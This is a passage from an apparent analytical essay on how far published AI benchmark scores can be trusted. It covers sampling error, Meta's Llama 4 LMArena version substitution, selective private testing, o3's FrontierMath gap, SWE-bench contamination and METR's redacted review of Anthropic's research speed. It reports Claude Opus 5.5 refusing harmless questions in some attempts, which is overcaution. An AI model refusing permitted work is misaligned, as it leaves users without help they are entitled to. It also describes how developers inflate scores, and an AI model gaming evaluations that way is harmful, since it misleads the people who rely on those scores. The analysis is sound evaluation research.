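If the 500 questions are a random sample of the questions one could have asked, the standard error of a score p on n questions is:

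standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 75% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500), or about 1.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 71% to 79%. Halving the error would take 2,000 questions.

The error is larger for a comparison of two models. If each took its own sample of 500 questions, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 2.7 points, and a lead of less than about 5.4 points could easily be luck. Models usually take the same test, which reduces the error because only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. Suppose there are 40 such questions out of 500, and model A gets 25 right while model B gets 15. Model A leads by two points with a standard error of 1.3, so its lead could still be luck. Outsiders can do this calculation only if they have the results for each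 question.

For this reason, many published leads are smaller than they look. With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 physics problems, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Opus solved nothing that Astra missed, so they disagreed on three problems. If the two models were equally good, one or the other would win all three disagreements a quarter of the time.

Someone who reruns a test on the same questions should get a closer match, because the choice of questions affects both runs equally and only the model's own randomness remains. Suppose a model always solves 300 of the 500 questions, never solves 50, and solves each of the other 150 half of the time. Its average score is 75%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points from run to run. A rerun score of 73% would be unremarkable, but 65% would almost certainly mean that something else had changed.

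Because of the same randomness, a developer can raise its published score by repeating a test in private. With this model, a company that made five runs and published only the best would gain about 1.4 points on average. An outsider couldn't detect this from the published score, since a single rerun would usually fall within the expected range.

### One right answer or sixteen

An average score can also hide what kind of mistakes a model makes. Suppose two models both score 90%, but one always fails the same tenth of the questions, while the other has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt at any question. If each model tries every question four times, the first gets all four attempts right on 90% of the questions and the second on only about 66%. Users can learn to avoid the first model's weak spots, but they have to check every answer from the second.

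Kelly and colleagues designed their test to measure this. It has 544 prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that are not steaming, arranged in 136 families of four similar prompts. Each model tried each prompt six times. Four attempts can be chosen from six in 15 ways, and the researchers estimated the model's chance of four successes in a row as the fraction of those 15 groups that contain no failures. A model that succeeds five times out of six gets 83% on an ordinary score but 5/15, or 33%, on this stricter one. To get a whole family right, a model must succeed on all four attempts at each of the four prompts, or sixteen times in total.

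| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on all sixteen tries. Under the stricter requirement, GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 grew from 6.6 points to 29.4. If GPT-6.2 Astra's failures had been spread at random across tries, it would have been right all sixteen times on only 70% of prompts (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because its failures were concentrated on a few prompts. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time and half from prompts that it sometimes got right.

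These figures don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model had failed during development. They also don't show that people are more consistent. Human testers working without tools solved 90.8% of the sampled prompts, but they tried each one only once. If human errors were random, a person with that success rate would succeed sixteen times in a row only 21% of the time. The results do show that a single-try score leaves out how consistently a model succeeds, which users need to know and an outsider can measure by paying for more attempts.

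Refusals count as failures in this test. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer harmless questions in 1.6% of attempts, and those refusals alone lowered its score on the strict measure by 4.4 points. A developer that ran the same model internally without its usual safety filters could get a higher score, and both scores would be correct for the setup each side tested.

### Llama 4 and the choice of version

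A gap between two scores that is too large to be chance could be due to fraud, a difference in setup or a faulty test. Fraud here means knowingly reporting a false result, or passing off one model's result as another's. Outsiders cannot determine intent from scores alone, so establishing fraud takes documents or testimony from people who were involved.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. Its launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces, gave a score of 1417 on LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena), where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The site turns the votes into a chess-style rating, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Maverick's score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

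Meta earned this score with a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which was different from the model that people could download. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of its contests, and The Decoder reports that this version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers in them, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site added the ordinary version, which by April 11 ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to AIChief.

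In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. Meta also mentioned an "experimental chat version" in its launch announcement, but presented the score as a selling point of Maverick without saying that the downloadable model would behave differently.

Stronger evidence came later from Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* (January 2026) reports that he told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. LeCun was leaving on bad terms, but his account agrees with what outsiders had already found on LMArena. It suggests that the team deliberately tried to make one product look better than it was, though the individual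 scores may still have been real results for the versions Meta tested.

Outsiders discovered the substitution within days because they could download and try the released model. If Meta had offered Maverick only through its own service, it could have made the comparison harder by serving the experimental version for a while.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

A developer can also pick the best of several versions before it publishes anything. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million LMArena contests involving 243 models. It found that Meta tested 27 private versions in March 2025, just before the Llama 4 release, and that Google tested ten between January and March. The companies did not have to publish the scores of versions they discarded.

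Choosing the best score creates a bias even when all the versions are equally good. If each version's rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 ratings will on average be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by submitting two identical copies of a model from Cohere, the company where many of them worked. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

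LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that these two ratings have overlapping error margins, which is true, since they differ by only about 1.1 standard errors. But this supports the study's point, because the bias comes from choosing the highest of several ratings that differ only by chance. LMArena also argues that fresh votes after a model's release remove the bias over time. It puts the initial gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, far below what the study's simulation suggested. The study reports that simulation's results inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The gain also depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers had to choose.

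Fresh votes correct for luck, but not for a real difference in how much voters like a version. When Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model that were about equally good on other tests, the versions scored 1059 and 1097, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors. A company that tests many versions can find the one that best suits LMArena's voters, and that version's advantage will last. LMArena sees this as helping companies find their best models. That is fair if users everywhere have the same tastes as the voters, but Llama 4's chatty experimental version is a good reason to doubt that they do. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply did not address the discarded scores.

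Companies also collect the questions users ask their models on the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. In an experiment, training a model on a mixture with 70% LMArena data raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to real voters. Training on such data is less blatant than training on the test's answers, since users keep asking new questions, but it can still raise a rating more than it improves general ability.

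None of this shows fraud, since LMArena allowed private testing and says every developer could do it. Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic labs in those months and suspect that only some developers knew of the option. The rule was badly designed because it let companies report selectively without saying anything false.

### OpenAI's o3 and the two FrontierMath scores

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath. No earlier model had solved more than about 2%. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became public the same day. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the questions and the solutions, except for a planned set of 50 problems whose solutions Epoch AI would keep to itself. Epoch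 AI had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the arrangement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it.

OpenAI could therefore have trained o3 on the answers, but there is no evidence that it did. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer quotes Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI, who thought the score was legitimate but wrote that "we can't vouch for them until our independent evaluation is complete". Such an evaluation could compare o3's score on the 50 problems whose solutions were withheld with its score on the others. This would reveal only a large effect from training on the answers, because a score of 25% on 50 problems has a standard error of about 6 points.

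OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI's own test gave it around 10%, 15 points below OpenAI's score. According to BusinessGhana, OpenAI's score came from 180 problems and Epoch AI's from 290. With those sample sizes, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so chance cannot explain the gap.

The test conditions had changed. Gülen (2025) reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said at the launch that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", so the model had used much more computation per question. The question set also differed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used a more powerful internal harness, and that Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's runs.

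Tests by ARC Prize, which runs the abstract ARC-AGI puzzles mentioned earlier, confirmed that the model itself had also changed. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports that a preview version of o3 scored 75.7% on questions that ARC Prize does not publish, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, it told ARC Prize that the released model was different. It scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, according to The Decoder.

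The ARC tests support OpenAI's account, because an outside organisation found that the preview was far better than earlier models on questions OpenAI had not paid for. Epoch AI's 10% therefore does not show that OpenAI made up the 25%. OpenAI had also published a lower figure in December 2024, from a less generous setup, and it matched Epoch AI's result. The match is reassuring but partly lucky, because both the model and the questions had changed in the meantime.

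The evidence therefore points to a difference in setup. OpenAI disclosed it in part, but the score people remembered came from a model and a computing budget that customers never got. Epoch AI had the same trouble with o3-mini, a smaller model, and could only list possible causes. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes its comment that "We lack full insight into their methods."

An earlier model, OpenAI's o1, had led to a similar dispute when Alejandro Cuadron ran it on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2025) attributes the gap to changes OpenAI made to the test setup and calls this gaming, though he concedes that the changes could perhaps be justified. Whether it was gaming depends on how the score was used. A developer may reasonably want to show what its model can do with the best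 tools, but it should not put that score in a table beside rivals' scores from plainer setups.

### The test that OpenAI gave up

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from public Python projects. A model gets a description of a bug and the unrepaired code, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI created this version in August 2024 by having software engineers check 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, with three reviewers for each. It quickly became a standard measure of programming ability.

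On February 23, 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct fix did not need. One problem required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned.
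- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things outside the task, such as repairs to two further bugs that the description left out.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the test. If no model could solve them legitimately, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, which would mean solving nearly 97% of the sound problems.

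Contamination could also produce such a score. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the problem description did not specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the developers of Django, the software in question, had added this parameter around version 4.1. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memorization could therefore produce a gain of that size, but it may not explain the whole rise, since earlier models may have memorized some fixes too.

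OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every problem over 15 turns, looking for signs that they had memorized the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the task for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both when given only a problem's ID number. GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed them in its questions. Another model therefore checked the strongest cases for leaks, and OpenAI's staff manually reviewed the examples they published.

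OpenAI questioned its competitors' models from the outside, as any paying customer could. Such questioning can prove that a model has seen a problem but not that it hasn't, because a model may benefit from having trained on a solution it fails to recite. The `edit_only` example also depended on reading GPT-5.2's full reasoning, which customers normally cannot see.

Contamination can happen without cheating, because the problems and their fixes are on public websites that developers use for training, and a company would have to take care to keep them out. In this case, the test was faulty, and contamination affected all three companies OpenAI examined. An outside rerun would not have exposed the contamination, because it would have produced the same inflated score. An outsider who confirms a score provides evidence that the developer reported it honestly, but does not show that the score measures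 ability.

Epoch AI still runs the test but labels it "Flawed". Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* says that the organization uses only the 484 problems that work on its own computers, and that it substantially upgraded its harness in February 2026. Leaving out 16 problems can by itself change a score. A model that solves 375 of the 500 problems scores 75%, but on the smaller set it would score between 74.2% and 77.5%, depending on how many of the omitted problems it had solved.

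### Correct answers marked wrong

Faulty tests can also make models look worse than they are. Chandra and colleagues collected physics problems and answers from specialists, and at first marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems it had solved. When the specialists rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and Astra's answer was right in every case after they corrected them. On a test of 50 problems, each such error lowers a model's score by two percentage points. Astra's final score was 98%. It missed one problem, which none of the agents solved and whose wording the researchers admit involves some wordplay.

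People usually look for mistakes in an answer key only when a strong model disagrees with it. This tends to raise scores, because nobody rechecks the answers marked correct. This bias probably did little harm here, since the answers were long numbers that an agent was unlikely to match by accident. It matters more for the SWE-bench audit, which covered only problems that o3 often failed and so could not find tests that let bad fixes through.

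Epoch AI first checked a sample of FrontierMath problems and found that about one in 20 needed correcting, but its update of June 12, 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Both o3 scores came from the old version. So did an estimate from the time of GPT-5 that all the models then available could together solve less than 70% of the problems, even with repeated attempts. Some of the rest may have seemed too hard for the models because the official answers were wrong.

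Kelly and colleagues also reviewed their test of easy questions before publishing it. Of 251 families of prompts that had already passed a check by human testers, they threw out 115 for ambiguous wording, wrong answers, grading problems or unfaithful variants. They used one AI model to grade the answers and another to examine those marked wrong. The second judged that 3% of these, or about 0.3% of all attempts, were possibly right, so the grading of the finished test seems sound.

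Such errors matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of a test's questions have wrong official answers. A weak model that solves 20% of the sound questions fails 81% of the test, and the wrong answers account for only about 6% of its failures. A strong model that solves 95% of the sound questions fails 9.75% of the test, and the wrong answers account for about half of its failures. Even a perfect model would score only 95%, less than five points higher. Scores would level off there, and anyone who did not check the questions might think that the models had stopped improving.

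## What can be learned from models that outsiders cannot run?

Outsiders can rerun a test only after a company releases the model, and the leading companies usually have better, unreleased models. The December 2026 post in which Kaplan published Anthropic's losses also gave an AECI of 186.3 for an internal model. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) compared this with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best model that customers can use. At Anthropic's recent pace of about 29 points a year, the 6.9-point gap is nearly three months of progress.

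Evidence about these models comes from evaluators the company gives access to, the company's own summaries, and the models' outputs, such as mathematical proofs. Readers often cannot check the trends that evaluators and companies describe. Anyone can check a proof, but one proof is very little evidence of a trend.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

The most detailed outside account of unreleased models is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from the company's use of AI in its own research.

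Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a longer list from METR that includes measures of pretraining and RL, the training compute used in each area, and forecasts for a future model.

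METR did not run the unreleased models, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try them. Their scores therefore come from tests that the developer ran and METR analysed but did not reproduce. If Anthropic had given its newest models a larger token budget than the older ones, METR might have learned of this from the records or an interview, but it could not have found out by repeating the test.

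But METR got the date when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, which a few test runs could not have provided. These dates help in studying a trend because release dates also depend on when a company decides to sell a model. If a company finishes two models six months apart but holds back the first for four months and the second for one, it releases them only three months apart, and progress looks twice as fast as it was.

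### How much faster did the models improve?

In METR's main analysis, AECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The table converts METR's estimates into points per year, assuming an earlier rate of 15 points a year. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent trend in METR's chart at 29 points a year, and dividing that by 1.9 gives roughly 15.

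| Estimate | Pace compared with before | AECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9× | 29 |
| 95% interval of the main analysis | 1.5× to 2.8× | 23 to 42 |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× | 17 to 44 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× | 21 |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it understates the total uncertainty. METR got the wider range, which has hardly any acceleration at its low end, by changing other assumptions, including how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

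Such assumptions matter more as models approach a benchmark's maximum score. Under the ECI formula, going from 50% to 55% on the ARC-AGI puzzles adds about 1.0 point of capability, while going from 90% to 95% adds about 3.6. The second gain is larger only because of the assumed shape of the curve. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming saturated, so Anthropic's newest models increasingly score in the range where the assumption matters most.

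METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The earlier figures for Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

It is also hard to tell a faster trend from a single jump. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models above Opus, its previous top family. If the old trend of 15 points a year had continued and Mythos had added 14 points at once, AECI would have risen by 29 points that year, the same as if the trend had nearly doubled. Only later results could separate the two explanations, since over the next six months the old trend would add 7.5 points and the faster one 14.5.

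Mowshowitz thinks a single jump is defensible if only the public models are counted, but not if the internal models are included. Adding the internal models' scores raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The scores that count most against a single jump therefore come from models that outsiders cannot test.

dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump combined with a smaller change of pace also fitted well. After a jump at Mythos, the trend was 1.63 times as steep as before, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks later. dprkay suspects the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently, but also points out that the error bars are big enough for the whole pattern to be noise.

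METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. They limited this conclusion to well-specified tasks. This limit is important because Naam found that the length of task OpenAI's models could complete in the company's own work grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts implied. Anthropic seems likely to have sped up, but the public data support "somewhat faster" better than any particular multiple.

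### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact anything in the assessment that was not already public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended on it. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks.

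Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since a competitor could save months by learning which methods had worked. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same information would let outsiders judge its claims. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reason, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

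dprkay found that the assessment quotes an Anthropic researcher whose favoured explanation for the speed-up appears only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". Readers cannot find out what that factor is or whether METR had good grounds for giving it less weight.

The value of the assessment then depends largely on whether METR is competent and independent. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, but the company gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. METR says on its website that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given it access and tokens. One team member discussed a job with Anthropic during the period and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies if it criticises redactions.

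It is harder to tell whether Anthropic would have wanted a higher or lower estimate. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that the assessment took place while the company was preparing to sell shares, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down during the same weeks. Rapidly improving models may appeal to investors, but regulators may see them as a reason to intervene.

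METR's judgement is more credible because its team, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected a substantial acceleration, and because it has criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR also considered the survey too small and too coarse to show much about the overall risk.

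METR nevertheless agreed with the February report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It could agree because Anthropic had released the model. METR had run its own tests, and nobody had reported the model automating a whole field of research. For an unreleased model, outsiders have no such evidence to make up for weak evidence from the company.

Full publication would have let others join the argument, though it would not have settled everything. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both Anthropic and METR were unsure how to combine it. When METR analysed OpenAI's published losses later that month, gw could respond with a rival explanation based on the dates of particular models. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can do that with the redacted evidence.

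### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August 2026 risk report allows a direct comparison between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote in private. In the public version, the company said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

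Brinsa describes the private version, which METR could read. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a pace 1.97 times the old one.

The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but it was a poor summary because a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

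The exact number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company reaches it when capabilities are improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of July 15 were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

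Some of this disagreement depends on whether one counts the whole speed-up or only AI's share of it. Suppose progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR estimates. AI then contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so the pace with AI's contribution alone would be about 1.7 times the old one. By that measure, "not yet by a factor of 2" would still have been true in October. Counting the whole speed-up, because AI plausibly caused most of it, would put Anthropic almost at the threshold.

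### Did AI cause the speed-up?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI accounted for most of the extra speed by October 2026. The 80% figure is a guess, which METR calls substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about AI's share. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, and one of those two considered it the biggest factor. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speed to AI.

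Outsiders have tried to estimate the answer from the figures that remain. Cotra asks how much more productive researchers would have to be for capabilities to improve twice as fast. Progress comes from more training compute and better methods. If each normally contributes half and compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the rate of progress. If methods normally contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for doubts about the size and cause of the speed-up.

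Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important, in the sense that

pace of new methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, research needs four to nine times as much labour to move two to three times as fast. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because researchers who work faster use up the easy ideas sooner. This is close to Anthropic employees' impression that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

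The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The employees gave their impressions by reacting with emoji to informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on the square root. If labour mattered more than experiments, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the same pace would need only 2.7 to 4.8 times as much labour.

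Kwa (2026), also at METR, started instead from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa put this figure into several economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. These models assume that a line of code is worth as much as before, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs than people do. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

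*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that data from OpenAI are evidence against METR's explanation. In November, OpenAI reported that its researchers' use of coding tools and tokens had grown about tenfold since July, and that lines of code per contributor had also risen steeply. But experiments per researcher had nearly stopped growing. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, one would expect a clear effect at OpenAI too.

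This is a reasonable objection, though a count of experiments doesn't measure their quality. A shortage of chips could also keep the number flat while AI helped researchers choose better experiments. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. The two companies may have had different bottlenecks. OpenAI's figures do show why lines of code and tokens are poor measures of research progress, because both can grow enormously while the number of experiments barely changes.

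### Did large-scale RL simply reach Anthropic later?

nostalgebraist offers a rival reading that needs none of the confidential data. It starts from the two separate breaks in the public ECI, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. At each company, the pace roughly doubled, and did so only once.

Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, which were not good enough in 2024 to help much. nostalgebraist questions why Anthropic's speed-up should have a different explanation, since large-scale RL could have caused both. If AI assistance had caused a second doubling, the record ECI should now be rising at four times its original pace, but it is not. On this account, Anthropic overtook OpenAI because it had been improving slightly faster before either company sped up.

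METR's finding about compute does not rule this out, because a company that uses little RL can greatly increase its use without adding much to its total training compute. METR saw how Anthropic divided its training compute between areas, which may have been enough to test nostalgebraist's idea, but readers cannot see that breakdown.

Anthropic's loss curve, published a month after the assessment, gives some support to the RL explanation. Kaplan stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on RL, and the losses of Anthropic's released models fell in 2026 at about the same pace as in earlier years. A commenter on Lifland's post noticed that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 appear to share a pretraining run on the chart. If so, any improvement between those two models came from later training. But the losses of the newest internal models fell faster, so pretraining may have contributed to the most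 recent gains.

The timing is a problem for nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic's models had already gained from reasoning by early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored much higher than its predecessor with the same loss, so RL cannot have arrived all at once in late 2025. The explanation works only if Anthropic began using RL on a much larger scale in late 2025, which is possible, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

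METR and nostalgebraist also disagree less about the start of the speed-up than their conclusions suggest, because METR thinks other factors were important in late 2025. They differ on why Anthropic's pace stayed high through 2026. If Anthropic's AECI curve keeps getting steeper, a single change of training method will be a hard explanation to defend. A straight line would not settle the question, because Cotra argues that ideas get harder to find, so AI would have to help more each year just to maintain the faster pace.

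For now, the later arrival of large-scale RL seems a good explanation for how the speed-up began. METR's 80% figure could still be right about October 2026, but the public evidence doesn't strongly favour it over nostalgebraist's account.

### Google DeepMind's steady line

Google DeepMind reached nearly the opposite conclusion about its own work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that the company found no significant speed-up in October, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

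Google's result makes it less likely that every leading developer had doubled its pace by the autumn of 2026. It does not contradict METR, which studied another company, and it fits nostalgebraist's idea that developers speed up at different times. But Google chose and ran the tests for its index itself, and its conclusion has not had an assessment like METR's.

A steady trend is also weak evidence that the pace hasn't changed recently. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year and each new model's score is uncertain by 3 points either way. If the pace had doubled three months earlier, the latest model would be only 3.75 points above the old trend. Google could easily mistake this for one unusually good model. An index can also keep rising steadily because researchers replace old tests with harder ones as models improve, a possibility that dprkay raises for ECI and AECI as well.

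Google also reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. If the other 12% had once taken 12% of the work and now took none, staff could complete about 1.14 times as many changes. The gain could be larger, because this estimate leaves out any time that AI saves on the 88%. Still, it shows how AI can write most of a company's code without doubling the pace of its research.

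Google says that more compute made Argon better than the trend predicted, which would support the scaling hypothesis if true. To test this, outsiders would need to know how much compute was used to train Argon and to separate the effect of compute from that of the organisational changes made at the same time. A single model could also beat the trend by luck.

The company's account changed within weeks. In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building new models a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This and the earlier statement could both be true if the help became important only after October, or if it made releases more frequent without making the index rise faster. The published figures are not enough to tell which.

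### A proof that anyone can check

On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics, followed the next day. OpenAI published both versions on October 26 with the announcement *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result also implies other central conjectures of analysis, including the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which human mathematicians had settled in three dimensions only the year before.

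A Lean proof starts with a precise statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses. A small program called the kernel checks that every later step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and anyone can download the file and run this check. People still have to read the statement and definitions to confirm that they express the conjecture, but this takes far less work than checking the whole argument, and they don't have to trust OpenAI or its model.

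The proof avoids most of the problems that make a benchmark score hard to interpret. Checking it doesn't require an answer key that might be wrong. The model could not have memorised it from a published source, since nobody had published a proof. Its validity also doesn't depend on how many attempts OpenAI made or how much computation it used.

The proof therefore shows at least that OpenAI's models, with whatever tools, help and computing they had, could solve a problem that specialists had failed to solve for 35 years. This is strong evidence that such systems can do more than repeat arguments from their training data. Critics of the strongest version of the scaling hypothesis will also have to look beyond proving hard theorems for an example of work that today's methods cannot do.

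Readers cannot judge a model's reliability from a single proof. Suppose a company tries its model on 1,000 open problems. If the model has a 0.5% chance of solving each one, it has a 99% chance of solving at least one. A model with a 0.1% chance on each would still have a 63% chance of solving at least one. Both models would probably produce a proof, although the first is five times as likely to solve a given problem.

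Counting proofs over time does not solve this. A model with a 2% success rate will solve about two problems out of 100. If the company then tries 1,000 similar problems, the same model will solve about 20. The number of published proofs grows tenfold even though the model has not improved. Inferring a trend requires knowing which problems each model tried, including the ones it failed to solve, and how much computing and human help it had.

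A proof also doesn't show what made it possible. The file would be the same whether OpenAI had used a larger pretraining run, more RL, longer reasoning or a lot of advice from mathematicians. Pachocki's chart is meant to link abilities to pretraining by marking them at particular levels of pretraining loss, so a future proof could show whether OpenAI had predicted an ability correctly. Outsiders could check that proof on their own computers, but they would still have to rely on OpenAI's figure for the model's loss.

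## How far can missing or biased results distort a trend?

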